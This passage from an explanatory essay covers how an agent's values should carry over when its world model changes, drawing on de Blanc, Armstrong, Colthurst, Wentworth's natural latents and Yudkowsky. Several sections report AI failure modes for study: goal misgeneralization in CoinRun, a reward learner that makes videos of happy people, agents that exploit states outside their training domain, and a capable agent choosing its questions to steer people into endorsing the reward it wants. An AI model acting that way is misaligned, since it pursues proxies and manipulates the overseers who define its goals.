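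Armstrong also suggests that the strange extensions tend to cancel out. In one, you stop valuing human life tomorrow, and in another, you value it twice as much, so the average of 0 and 2 is the old value of 1. But Filan points out that averaging the ordinary extension with its exact opposite gives zero, which leaves the agent indifferent to everything. So averaging helps only if we have already decided which candidates to include and how much weight to give each. Armstrong accepts that this is just like the problem of induction, the question of why past observations are evidence about future ones.

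### Colthurst's line of a hundred positions

In a 2013 response to de Blanc, Thomas Colthurst proposed a way to choose between the candidates. He imagines a robot on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. The robot's utility is the number of its position, so it wants to be at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the line really has a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99, with ten new ones for each old one.

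If φ maps each new position to the old one that contains it, de Blanc's rule gives positions 0 to 9 a utility of 0, positions 10 to 19 a utility of 1, and so on. Utility rises in steps, so the robot has no preference between positions 90 and 99. Colthurst thinks the robot probably wants something smoother, such as a utility of x/10 at position x. One reader objected that de Blanc's φ can give probabilities, so it could shift gradually from one old position to the next and remove the jumps. That is true, but someone still has to choose how the probabilities change with position.

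Colthurst's own solution starts with a prior over utility functions, which says how plausible each one is before we consult the old values. The robot should adopt the most plausible function for which

average of U_new(y), over all y with φ(y) = x, equals U_old(x).

This is the averaged form of value correspondence, which weights each new position equally. The staircase satisfies it exactly. Under the utility x/10, positions 10 to 19 have utilities from 1.0 to 1.9, which average 1.45 instead of 1. Every other group of ten is also too high by 0.45, so subtracting 0.45 from every utility corrects the averages without changing any preference.

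Both functions pass, but they can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose we subtract 0.15 for each step the robot takes. With the straight line, the robot never moves, because a step adds only 0.1. With the staircase, a robot at position 84 walks to position 90 and stops there, because the move adds 1 and the six steps subtract only 0.9.

Many other candidates satisfy the constraint, because it gives only ten equations for a hundred unknown utilities. One is a sawtooth, which falls by 0.1 with each step inside a group of ten and jumps up at the start of the next group. It can match all ten averages exactly, but a robot with these utilities would stop at position 90, even though its only original goal was to reach the right-hand end.

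### Smoothness, symmetry and simplicity

What to want in new cases then depends on the prior over utility functions. Colthurst says this prior should come from meta-preferences, which are preferences about what our preferences should be like, but he admits that this only names the problem. He suggests favouring utility functions that are smooth, symmetrical and simple.

Smoothness rules out the sawtooth, but whether it favours the straight line over the staircase depends on how we measure it. If we add up the sizes of the changes from one position to the next, the staircase is smoother, with a total of 9 against the line's 9.9. If we square the changes before adding them, the staircase's total is still 9, but the line's is only 0.99. By this second measure, a curve that levels off at both ends is slightly smoother than the line, and a robot with that curve would gain very little from its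 last few steps.

We also have to decide which states count as neighbours. Colthurst suggests that two states are close if the robot's actions can take it from one to the other. If someone builds a railway directly connecting the two ends of the line, the best and worst positions become neighbours, and the preference for smoothness pulls their utilities together. A new railway seems like a bad reason to change the robot's utilities.

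Colthurst's second suggestion is that if we can rearrange the states without affecting how the robot's actions work, its utilities should also stay the same. This is more useful for the agent that values mass. In relativity, the laws are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity relative to each other, and so are the sum of the rest masses and the mass of the system. The agent might instead have valued the sum of the bodies' energies divided by c², but that sum depends on the observer. For our two bodies at 0.6c, it is 2.5 kg to an observer midway between them and 3.125 kg to one riding on either body. Symmetry gives us a reason to reject this candidate, but it doesn't help us choose between the other two.

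Requiring a utility function to be symmetrical can also conflict with the goal itself. Swapping the ends of the robot's line changes nothing important if we also swap its left and right moves. A fully symmetrical utility function would therefore give both ends the same value, even though the robot's aim was to prefer one of them.

Preferring simple rules is the best defence against grue, because exceptions take extra words to state. But the length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. A mathematician would probably consider x/10 simpler than the staircase, which also rounds the result down, but many programming languages round down automatically when they divide whole numbers. Similarly, the sum of rest masses is simple for an agent that already has a list of bodies, and the mass of the system is simple for an agent that already knows the total energy and momentum.

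The simplest candidate can also be the wrong one. Armstrong gives the example on AXRP of an AI that learns its goal from videos of happy people. The goal of producing such videos fits the training data perfectly, and he expects the goal of making people happy to be less simple or a worse fit. He says he doesn't want to rely too heavily on complexity to rule out bad candidates.

These preferences help remove absurd candidates but leave many sensible ones. In one of Colthurst's examples, a robot is cautious about some resource and would rather have one unit for certain than an even chance of two. It then discovers another resource. The axiom of invariant risk preferences proposed by Karni and Vierø would preserve the robot's ranking of gambles over the old resource, but wouldn't determine whether it should be equally cautious about the new one. Colthurst thinks there is no right answer in advance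 and that the designer has to supply one.

### How physicists choose between extensions

In physics, too, several theories can agree with everything known so far. Around 1905, Max Abraham's theory of the electron competed with one that Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein had reached in different ways. Both theories predicted that faster electrons would be harder to deflect. At one per cent of the speed of light, their predictions differ by only about one part in 100,000. At 60 per cent, an electron is 1.19 times as hard to deflect as a slow one in Abraham's theory, and 1.25 times as hard in Lorentz and Einstein's.

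Walter Kaufmann had been measuring fast electrons since 1901. His early results seemed to contradict Einstein, but later versions of the experiment, up to about 1915, supported Einstein. Physicists could test the competing theories by measuring electrons, so they didn't have to ask which was the more natural extension of Newton's mechanics.

Measurement can't settle new cases for the agent that values mass. Measurements at 0.6c would confirm that the rest masses add up to 2 kg and that the mass of the system is 2.5 kg. A physicist can use each quantity where it is needed, but the agent has to decide how much each is worth. Something other than more measurements of mass would have to do for the agent what Kaufmann's electrons did for physicists.

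Armstrong says in the interview that old concepts in physics usually have one clear successor, though perhaps only because physicists have discarded the others. Everyday concepts often have several. For example, he thinks our ordinary idea of temperature led both to the physicist's definition and to the study of how hot or cold people feel. A hospital that wants to keep its patients warm may have to choose between the two, since someone with a fever can shiver in a hot room.

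New observations still help by revealing where the candidates disagree. Armstrong describes a program that learns to label pictures of two zeros, one above the other, as "zero", and pictures of two ones as "one". It could rely on the upper digit, the lower digit, or any small piece of either. If it is then given unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it can detect that the upper and lower digits may differ, but the pictures don't show which digit the label was meant to describe.

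### When an agent can leave the old domain

A physicist who extends a theory wrongly will make bad predictions about fast bodies, but the mistake doesn't make fast bodies more common. An agent's utility function affects which states come about. If it gives high values to states outside the old domain, the agent has a reason to produce them.

In Armstrong's red cube example, suppose a robot on a production line has the reward function in the last column of the table. If it only sorts the objects that arrive, it will occasionally misjudge an unusual one. If it can manufacture objects, it will fill the world with smooth blue cubes that are dark at night, which its old goal never covered, because each is worth 2 and an ordinary red cube is worth only 1.

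The agent that values the mass of the system faces a similar temptation. At low speeds, it can increase that mass noticeably only by collecting more matter. At higher speeds, it can increase the mass without limit by accelerating the matter it already has. Two 1 kg bodies moving at 0.99c have a combined mass of about 14 kg. In practice, the agent would probably start by collecting matter such as gravel, because adding half a kilogram through speed takes as much energy as all the world's power stations generate in three or four hours. As long as gravel is cheap, nobody would notice which kind of mass the agent valued. The difference would appear once it had a great deal of energy and no more matter to collect.

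Even a program that isn't very powerful can show the same pattern. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved it, the trained programs usually ran to the right and ignored the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe failures of this kind, in which a program keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They show that this can happen even when the designers specified the reward correctly.

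An agent's choices also matter when an old state divides into new ones. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, imagine an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange. At first they think they can only divide it or fight over it. Then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so both can do better than they expected to by simply splitting the orange.

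London and Mohseni require the value you give an option now to equal the average value you expect to give it after thinking it over. Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 5. She might later value the seeds at 9 and the rind at 1, or the seeds at 6 and the rind at 4. If she expects an equal chance of getting either part, both pairs average 5. But if she can choose, she gets 9 in the first case and only 6 in the second, so how hard she should bargain for the seeds depends on the separate values, which the average doesn't determine. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly broad conditions, she should expect to gain by thinking before she acts. Their theorem takes her expectations about the result as given and doesn't establish which values she ought to reach.

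### Caution when the candidates disagree

Armstrong replies that an agent doesn't have to choose a single refactoring and act on it. It can keep several and, when it notices that they disagree, become more cautious or ask people what they want. This avoids having to settle every strange case in advance.

He proposes a measure of how serious the disagreement is. We find the best result each candidate could achieve if the agent followed it alone, and take the weighted average of those results. Then we subtract the best result the agent could achieve by following the weighted average of the candidates. The difference is never negative, and a large one means that no single plan scores well on all the candidates.

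In the choice between 2.2 kg of gravel and the two moving bodies, with equal weight on the two kinds of mass, an agent following rest mass alone would choose the gravel and get 2.2. One following the mass of the system alone would choose the moving bodies and get 2.5, so the average is 2.35. An agent following the mixture would choose the moving bodies, which it values at 2.25, over the gravel at 2.2. The difference between 2.35 and 2.25 is 0.1. If the bodies are moving at 300 metres a second, the gravel has more of both kinds of mass, so all three agents choose it and the difference is zero. The measure therefore ignores disagreements that don't affect the agent's choice, which seems right.

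When the measure is high, the agent could aim for a compromise. One of Armstrong's suggestions is to maximise log(R₁) + log(R₂), which is equivalent to maximising R₁ × R₂. Suppose an AI has ten hours to divide between making people happy and making videos of happy people, and each hour adds 1 to the corresponding reward. Spending five hours on each gives the largest product, 25, while a split of nine and one gives only 9. The AI would therefore spend half its time making people happy and half making videos.

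But utility functions have no natural zero, and this compromise depends on one. Adding 10 to every value of the video reward doesn't change how it ranks outcomes. Yet an equal split now gives 5 × 15 = 75, while spending all ten hours on people gives 10 × 10 = 100, so the AI makes no videos at all. We would be pleased with that result, but we could just as easily have added 10 to the other reward, and then the AI would make only videos. The compromise also doesn't help when one candidate is the exact opposite of another, as in Filan's example of the bank balance. Armstrong agrees that directly opposed values don't combine well, and calls this kind of mixture a placeholder for a better method.

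A cautious agent must also recognize when caution is needed. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes a program that asks for help only when it is uncertain. The correct label depends on one feature, but in the training data a second, irrelevant feature usually accompanies it, and the program learns to rely on both. When the two later disagree, the program can be highly confident but wrong, and so fail to ask for help when it most needs it. Armstrong's method might avoid this because it keeps several candidates instead of relying on one model's confidence, but only if the correct candidate is among them. He considers finding the correct candidate harder than choosing it from a list. *CoinRun* (2023), which cites his work, presents a method that should solve many tests of this kind, but calls it only a first step towards programs that can extend their goals to any new environment.

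Asking people also has limits, and Armstrong describes it as a stopgap for current systems. A sufficiently capable agent might be able to predict that different honest questions would lead people to endorse different goals. By choosing which question to ask, it would in effect choose its own reward function.

Armstrong also distinguishes between a preference that people have but haven't fully stated and one they haven't settled yet. If the programmer who told the agent to value mass wanted to stock a warehouse, asking her one question would be enough to rule out accelerating the stock. If she just liked the idea of more mass in the world, she may never have had a view about bodies moving at 0.6c, and asking her would make her invent one.

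## Does a better theory keep the concepts that the values refer to?

The agent that valued mass could choose among several successors to that concept in relativity, but de Blanc's agent with the temperature goal could find nothing in quantum physics that matched its old concept. Before asking what either agent should want, we can ask which concepts of an old theory must reappear in any better one.

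John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, asked this question in 2020. He thought there should be a theorem behind the correspondence principle and the novelist Greg Egan's looser slogan, "it all adds up to normality". A model that predicts data well must, trivially, predict the patterns in that data. Wentworth wanted to know which patterns also require the model to contain a matching structure. He suspected, for example, that any good enough model of his surroundings would have some structure corresponding to a flower, even if flowers weren't among its basic objects. One reader replied that there could be no absolute guarantee, because with some effort you can write a perverse program that breaks any such rule.

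### Two thermometers in one house

A small example illustrates Wentworth's first theorem. A house has one thermometer in the kitchen and one in the hall, and both show whole degrees. Each shows 10 or 11 when the heating is off and 20 or 21 when it is on. The heating is on half the time, and the table gives the probability of each pair of readings.

| | Hall 10° | Hall 11° | Hall 20° | Hall 21° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
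| **Kitchen 10°** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Kitchen 11°** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Kitchen 20°** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **Kitchen 21°** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

A theory of the house can use latent variables to explain the link between the readings. These are quantities that don't appear in the data, such as the state of the boiler. The explanation is complete if, once we know the latent variables, the kitchen reading gives no further information about the hall reading. Different theories might use very different latent variables, but Wentworth's theorem identifies what they must all contain. In this house, that is a single bit: whether the heating is on.

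Suppose a theory had a latent state in which the heating was on with probability 0.9. In that state the kitchen would be warm 90% of the time, and so would the hall. Since the explanation is complete, the two readings would also be independent, so the kitchen would be warm and the hall cold 9% of the time. But the zeros in the table mean that this never happens. The same argument rules out every probability except 0 and 1, so each latent state must determine whether the heating is on.

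Wentworth also proved that such a variable exists only in cases like this one. The definition of a complete explanation allows a theory that uses the kitchen reading itself as its latent variable, because someone who already knows the kitchen reading learns nothing about the hall from hearing it again. It allows a theory that uses the hall reading in the same way. Anything that every complete explanation contains must therefore be something we can work out from the kitchen thermometer alone, and also from the hall thermometer alone. If we write the readings as X₁ and X₂, there must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that

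f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

every time. For this shared variable to be a complete explanation itself, X₁ and X₂ must also be independent once we know its value. So the variable exists exactly when the observables vary independently apart from a deterministic constraint. In a table, that means separate blocks with zeros everywhere else, although we may have to rearrange the rows and columns to see them.

Few pairs of measurements look like this, but we can often apply the theorem to quantities calculated from them. Wentworth's example is the gravitational constant. Physicists should get the same number when they calculate it from two different sets of measurements, however complicated the measurements are. Any future theory that accounts for both sets must then contain something that corresponds to the constant.

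### What a little noise does

The proof depends on the empty cells having probability zero. Suppose the thermometers occasionally go wrong, so that each empty cell gets a probability of 1/800 and each full cell drops from 100/800 to 99/800. The kitchen and hall readings then conflict about the heating one time in a hundred. Each reading still carries 0.92 bits of information about the other, compared with 1 bit before.

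But every pair of readings is now possible, so the only functions f₁ and f₂ that always agree are constants, which carry no information. Strictly, there is no longer anything useful that every complete explanation must contain. For instance, one theory might be that each thermometer misreports the heating about once in 200 readings. Another might be that the kitchen thermometer is always right and the hall one is wrong once in a hundred readings. Both theories give the same table. But when the thermometers disagree, under the first theory the heating is equally likely to be on or off, and under the second the kitchen thermometer is right. An agent whose goal was to keep the heating on would then have to choose between the theories.

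*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains how information theorists worked on this problem in the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner measured how much information two observers can each extract from their own data and be certain of agreeing on. Aaron Wyner measured how much information a complete explanation must contain. If two yes-or-no records agree 90% of the time, and yes and no are equally common, the observers can extract no information that they are certain to agree on. The records share 0.53 bits, and a complete explanation needs 0.87 bits. Wentworth's exact shared variable exists only when these three figures are equal, and almost any noise makes them differ. Since all real measurements are noisy, the exact theorem needs an approximate version before anyone can use it.

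### The maximum entropy version

Wentworth's other theorem from 2020 concerns models built by the method of maximum entropy, in which we choose the most spread-out probability distribution that fits the averages we know. Suppose one analyst knows only that each thermometer shows each of its four readings a quarter of the time. She should give each of the 16 pairs of readings a probability of 1/16, and an efficient code based on her model needs 4 bits per pair. Another analyst knows that both thermometers always read on the same side of 15°. Adding this fact to her model gives the original table, in which eight pairs have a probability of 1/8 each, and an efficient code then needs only 3 bits per pair.

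If we add to a new model an average that the old model got right, the combined model can't do worse than the new model alone, because the method can give that average a weight of zero. If the combined model does no better and there is a single best solution, the weight is zero, so the new model already implied that average. A new model therefore either reproduces the averages that the old model got right, or we can improve it by adding them.

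Wentworth admits that this seems rather trivial. It is close to the argument that old measurements constrain any new theory, but it adds a method for repairing a theory that fails. The averages can include complicated facts, such as whether two variables are independent. But an agent that wants the heating on needs more than correct averages, because it has to find something in the new theory that its goal can refer to.

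### Natural latents

Five years later, in *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell proved a result that allows for error. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables. Each agent has a latent variable that fully explains the link between the observables, but the two variables may differ. Alice might follow today's theory and Bob one that nobody has thought of yet. She wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of his, so that anyone who knows the state of his can work out the state of hers. De Blanc's φ requires the same thing, because it maps new states to old ones.

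Alice's variable already satisfies mediation, which means that the observables are independent once we know its value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that her guarantee holds exactly when the variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that its value can be worked out from each observable alone. They call a variable with both properties a natural latent. The proof follows the same lines as the thermometer example. Redundancy is sufficient because any variable that explains the link between the observables must contain whatever both of them record. It is necessary because Bob could use either observable as his latent variable, so Alice must be able to recover hers from each. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, the translation works in both directions.

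Their main physical example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and if we knew all their speeds, we could calculate the temperature of the room to within about two millionths of a degree. A cubic millimetre from the other side of the room would give almost the same answer, so temperature is redundant. Collisions scramble everything else, so once we know the temperature, the details of one sample are almost useless for predicting the other. An estimate from a single molecule would typically be wrong by about 80%, so the concept depends on there being a great many molecules.

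Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits. A yes-or-no question at even odds leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and one at odds of 99 to 1 leaves 0.08 bits. Suppose Bob's variable explains the link between two observables to within *a* bits, and each observable determines Alice's variable to within *b* bits. Then Bob's variable determines Alice's to within *a* + 2*b* bits.

For the faulty thermometers, Alice could use whether the kitchen reading is above or below 15°. The hall reading determines this to within 0.08 bits, so any complete explanation of the readings determines it to within 0.16 bits. We could conclude nothing from the exact theorem here, but the approximate one shows that every theory of the house must contain something very close to the state of the heating.

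The paper gives the example of a biased coin. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with 1,000 more flips. Unless the coin is almost fair, she gets the same answer both times. If she knows nothing about the bias beforehand, seeing the second batch leaves her with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer on average. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias would leave her with at most 0.12 bits.

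Carol's answer, "mostly heads", isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't fully explain why the batches are alike. A coin that gives 900 heads in one batch will probably give about 900 in the next, and "mostly heads" doesn't include that number. The guarantee still holds, because only the variable used to explain the similarity has to mediate. This helps with goals, since what an agent values often explains very little. It is enough that it can be determined from each of several parts of the world.

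### How precise the shared concept can be

The exact bias of a coin or a die carries over less well than a rough description such as "mostly heads". *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) describes two people who each roll the same loaded die many times. The die's bias completely explains why their results are alike. If one person sees the other's rolls, she has twice as much data, which halves the variance of her estimate of the bias and gives her half a bit of information. She gains this half bit however long the runs are, so neither person can ever fully recover the bias from their own rolls.

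Something similar happens with two normally distributed measurements. As their correlation approaches 1, the part of the best complete explanation that we can't recover from either measurement alone approaches half a bit. It vanishes only when the measurements are identical. We can reduce it by leaving a little of the agreement unexplained, but even the best compromise leaves an error of up to about a fifth of a bit on each side.

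A goal that depends on which side of the coin is favoured should therefore survive a change of theory better than a goal that depends on the exact bias. Values that referred to wide regions had a similar advantage in the particle-in-a-box example.

Some of the mathematics is unfinished. Wentworth and Lorell prefer latent variables that the observables determine, because an earlier version of their theory, which allowed randomness, gave weaker guarantees. *Natural Latents* announced a proof that whenever a natural latent with randomness exists, one without it does too. By July 2026 this was an open question again, with a $500 reward for settling it.

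### When the theories only nearly agree

So far we have assumed that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. An old theory and its successor almost never do. Even for slow bodies, for example, Newton's results differ slightly from Einstein's.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that two agents can make similar predictions but have very different natural latents. In its example, an engineer is almost certain that a telephone line transmits a million-bit message perfectly, while a customer is almost certain that the line is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's opinion a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Roughly 50 bits of evidence would change either person's mind, so by a standard measure their predictions are only 50 bits apart, which is small compared with a million. But the whole message is a natural latent for the engineer, while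 for the customer the input and output have nothing in common.

Some readers thought this was how things should be. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can completely change how researchers think the brain is organised. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep separate models of the working line and the broken one, instead of looking for one set of concepts that covers both.

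The engineer and the customer also disagree about nearly everything the line will do, whereas followers of Newton and Einstein would barely disagree about a thrown ball. So the example shows that the usual measure of closeness is the wrong one for this purpose, but not that concepts are lost when theories agree as closely as Newton's and Einstein's do about the ball. A later addition to the post proves a bound for one way of constructing the latent variable, but the bound gets worse as the number of observables grows.

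### Do different minds use the same concepts?

These theorems would matter little if the world had few natural latents, or if people and machines didn't use them. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth proposes that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts, and that people already have most of them. He thinks these concepts come from information that affects things far away. He has proved that, in worlds where each thing directly affects only its neighbours, noise wipes out all information over long distances except what is almost perfectly preserved.

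His favourite evidence is how babies learn words. A million-bit picture can take 2^1,000,000 forms, and a learner with no idea what sort of thing a word might refer to would need about that many labelled examples to learn "apple". Babies need only one or two, so they must already have picked out apples as the kind of thing that gets a name.

Neural networks also provide evidence. *Natural Latents* cites work that found what appear to be human concepts inside them, as well as successful merges of one network with another. It also cites Huh and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, are converging on the same internal representations. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Wentworth, adds that a network can memorise images made of random dots with random labels, but takes longer than it does with real pictures.

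Good performance alone does not guarantee shared concepts. Wentworth points out that a system could encrypt everything it received, work on data that looked like noise, decrypt the result and behave perfectly. He expects shared concepts to come from the need for strategies that still work when the data change a little.

A sceptic can explain the convergence more simply, as a result of the training data. People usually photograph things that interest them and often write about the same things, so image networks trained on those photographs and language models trained on that text would be expected to learn similar concepts. The best-documented similarities are also in simple features, such as detectors for edges and curves, which are an efficient way to encode almost any picture. There is less evidence for shared concepts of dogs or trees, and a single unit in one network responded to cat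 faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that produce them, and designed them to work at particular scales. A network trained only on simulations of folding proteins might have no concept of a chair. The sceptic can also point to the singular limits between physical theories, which may mean that concepts learned at one scale don't combine neatly with those learned at another.

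That is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent system will share our concepts. It is a weaker objection to value correspondence, which applies only where a new theory has to account for the old observations. Any theory that explains why the kitchen and the hall warm up together must contain something close to the state of the heating, whoever devised it. A network trained only on proteins makes no predictions about kitchens, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The sceptic's point becomes more serious if people put such a network in charge of a house, because they can't assume that it has the concepts their goals refer to.

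### What the theorems offer an agent with goals

People's goals mostly refer to latent variables. A person can want a tree in the garden without specifying its atoms. Wentworth says in the AXRP interview that he cares about things like windows and trees, not fluctuations in quantum fields. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* makes the general claim that human values take their inputs from latent variables in people's own models of the world.

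If a valued thing is a natural latent, or at least redundant, the theorems guarantee that a translation map φ exists for it. De Blanc's agent had no such guarantee. For example, the temperature of a living room can be measured in any of many small volumes of air. Any theory that explains why these measurements agree must have states that determine the temperature, even if the theory doesn't include atoms.

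The agent still has to find φ. The theorems guarantee that the new theory contains the information, but the function that extracts it could be very complicated, as it would be in Wentworth's encrypted system. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about language, where two speakers can be sure that their natural latents are equivalent and still need a lot of work to discover which words refer to which latents.

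The theorems also can't separate concepts that have always varied together. In a living room, the air's temperature and its molecules' average kinetic energy are the same natural latent, since each can be calculated from the other. Near absolute zero they stop varying together, and the guarantee doesn't apply there. Similarly, a theorem based on slow bodies doesn't determine whether the agent that values mass should choose gravel or fast-moving weights.

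Some valued things fail the conditions from the start. A widow who treasures her husband's wedding ring wants that ring and not a perfect copy. If someone had swapped the two long ago and left no trace, she could observe no difference in the ring or the rest of her house. A later theory could therefore explain everything she observes without a variable for which ring she has.

Pain meets the conditions only in some cases. When an adult burns a hand, the cry, the facial expression and the later description all indicate the same thing, and a theory that explains why they go together must contain something that determines whether they appear. A fetus shows fewer signs, and they are less reliably connected, so the guarantee is weak or absent. Dai's readers also found this case hard when they discussed whether physics threatens human values.

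Even when a concept survives, only a variable carries over, and the old theory may have been wrong about what it measured. Caloric theory, for example, held that hot water loses a fluid called caloric as it cools. By the standard of these theorems, the amount of caloric lost carried over into modern physics as the energy the water loses, even though modern physics has no such fluid.

A reader asked Wentworth whether a correspondence theorem would also preserve conclusions about what to do. He replied that if the old theory correctly identified opening the window as the best way to cool the room, that should still be the best way under the new theory. But he said that whether cooling the room is still the right thing to want depends on moral assumptions that the theorem doesn't supply. A householder who had paid to keep caloric indoors could learn that there was only energy. She could then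 keep paying or feel cheated, and neither response would violate a theorem about latent variables.

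## If a valued thing turns out to be made of something else, does the value pass on?

The householder who paid to keep caloric indoors still has to decide what to want. In the Arbital essay *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI alignment researcher, proposed that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X, unless we have some further reason to change. Y then takes X's place in the utility function. The essay models this rule on the demand that new theories "save the phenomena", such as the sunrise.

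### Warmth and moving molecules

Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, much as we want our friends to be happy, and wouldn't be content just to believe that it was. Scientists then suggest that heat is disordered molecular motion. One of these people pictures particles knocking into each other, feels nothing, and rejects the theory, which the scientists later prove.

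She could now despair and say that there is no heat in the universe, only particles that have no temperature of their own, and that hot water merely tricks her nerves. Or she could conclude that heat had parts all along, and that her bath is as warm as ever.

Yudkowsky defends the second response. He argues that "There is no such thing as heat" combines a report of what physicists found with a rule about values, that heat is worth wanting only if it is a basic ingredient of the world. No experiment supports that rule. He also explains why she felt nothing about the particles. Our emotions attach to the picture of the world we are born with, in which warmth is a simple quality, and don't automatically attach to models we learn later, so her lack of feeling is a fact about her imagination. He advises her to imagine warmth whenever she imagines the particles, and denies that this would be self-deception.

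He also suggests asking what she would have thought if she had grown up knowing about molecules and nobody had told her to be upset. She would probably still have enjoyed warm baths. This test works well for baths, but people can get used to almost anything they grow up with. A child who has always known that the family fortune came from fraud may find that unremarkable too, but we wouldn't take her calm as a sign that the fraud was all right.

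### Three agents

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that logic forces his answer. He compares three agents. The first is the confused woman, who is drawn to warmth, doubts that it exists, and wants to settle the matter. The second has lost every feeling about warmth and doesn't want those feelings back. The third feels about molecular motion the way people used to feel about warmth. The second and third are both consistent, because neither has an inner conflict or wants to become the other. If the confused woman wants only to be coherent, she has no reason to prefer one of these outcomes to the other.

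Utility functions illustrate the same point. Suppose the agent that values motion assigns 10 to a warm room and 0 to a cold one, while the indifferent agent assigns 0 to both. Neither violates any axiom of decision theory. The indifferent agent does fail value correspondence, because it no longer prefers a warm summer to a cold winter, and the old theory of heat was adequate for telling summers from winters. But a requirement to keep old preferences doesn't explain why someone should keep them.

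Yudkowsky appeals directly to her confused feelings. He thinks that a person who hasn't yet adopted any principles will see that it isn't sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. Giving up warmth alone wouldn't have this result, because she could still value music. But the principle behind her despair, that nothing made of parts can matter, would leave her with nothing to value, since music, friends and gardens are all made of parts. That is a good reason to reject the principle, but it has less force for someone who never held the principle and simply stopped caring about warmth when she learned what it was.

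Yudkowsky admits that one could call his argument circular, because it relies on a sense of what we "should" do that may itself need rescuing. He says we could equally call it self-consistent, since a person who carries out the rescue will still approve of it afterwards. But the agent who becomes indifferent will also approve of the change. Unlike a self-modifying machine, people can't delete a feeling by deciding that it is mistaken, so someone who has talked herself into indifference still enjoys the sun and may change her mind.

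### Having a thing and wanting it

The default is easiest to defend if the bridge law is an identity, so that warmth is molecular motion of a certain kind. Then whoever has the motion has the warmth itself, not a substitute. In the same way, anyone who owns a letter by George Orwell owns a letter by Eric Blair, because Orwell was Blair's pen name.

What people want depends on how they describe it to themselves. George Orwell was Eric Blair's pen name, so anyone who owns a letter by Orwell owns a letter by Blair. But a collector who has never heard of Blair can want a letter by Orwell without wanting one by Blair, and might throw away a note signed "Eric". So the fact that two things are identical doesn't by itself mean that someone who wants one wants the other.

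Once the collector learns who Blair was, she will want his letters too, in line with the default. But learning an identity can also make someone stop wanting a thing. Oedipus wanted to be married to Jocasta, and the thought of marrying his mother horrified him. When he learned that they were the same woman, the marriage horrified him. Identity is symmetrical, so it can't determine which of two conflicting attitudes should change. A diner who loves sweetbreads but hates the idea of eating glands has to decide whether the taste or the idea matters more.

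Yudkowsky's example avoids this difficulty because his people feel strongly about warmth but feel nothing about molecules. The default is most convincing in cases like this. His account of the emotions also gives the default some support, because it explains why people feel nothing about molecules without assuming that anyone has judged molecules to be worthless.

Consisting of something is also a weaker relation than being identical to it. Yudkowsky gives a sock as an especially clear example, since we can see that it is just threads woven into shape. If you unravel the sock, you still have all the threads, but they no longer keep your foot warm. The value has to pass to the threads in their woven arrangement. Likewise, an agent that moved its wish from warmth to the kinetic energy of molecules, without specifying that the motion must be disordered, could satisfy the wish by putting a cylinder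 of gas on a fast aeroplane, which wouldn't make the gas any warmer.

Even a correct identity can mislead us if we rewrite our wishes in the new terms. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, quote David Lewis's view of pain. Lewis thought that human pain is a neural state, because that state has the typical causes and effects of pain, but he denied that the concept of pain is the concept of that state. A Martian with different insides could be in pain because some other state had those causes and effects in him. If we moved our concern from pain to the human neural state, we would lose our reason to spare the Martian. It seems safer to keep X in the utility function and to value Y because it is an instance of X. Valuing warmth rather than molecular motion, for example, also covers the radiation in a hot oven, which is warm without containing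 any molecules.

### If the link is only a correlation

Suppose instead that warmth and molecular motion are separate properties that always occur together. An agent assigns a value of 10 to warm rooms and 0 to cold ones. Half of all rooms are warm, and the agent at first thinks that fast molecules are equally common in warm and cold rooms. By Jeffrey's rule, "the molecules in this room are fast" and "the molecules in this room are slow" then both have a value of 5. When the agent learns that warmth and fast molecules always occur together, the value of the first proposition rises to 10 and the value of the second falls to 0.

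The agent's utilities for warm and cold rooms haven't changed. It now values fast molecules as a sign of warmth, as a sailor welcomes a rising barometer without caring about mercury. On this reading, the agent's values don't need rescuing, because warmth still exists alongside the molecules. But the agent also has no reason to value the motion for its own sake. If someone broke the correlation and offered it motion without warmth, which would be impossible if the two were identical, it would get nothing it wanted.

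Yudkowsky also considers what would happen if the link between heat and motion were too complicated to picture. We might then feel that we were following an arbitrary bridging law, and fooling ourselves when we called the motion warm. He thinks his arguments should still apply, and they do if the link is an identity, however hard to picture. But we can't tell an identity from a perfect correlation by measurement, so our confidence about socks doesn't carry over to such a case.

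Whether two properties are identical or only correlated makes no difference to what the agent does in any situation anyone has encountered. It matters when an agent can build new kinds of things, because some of them might have one property without the other.

### One valued thing that turns out to be two

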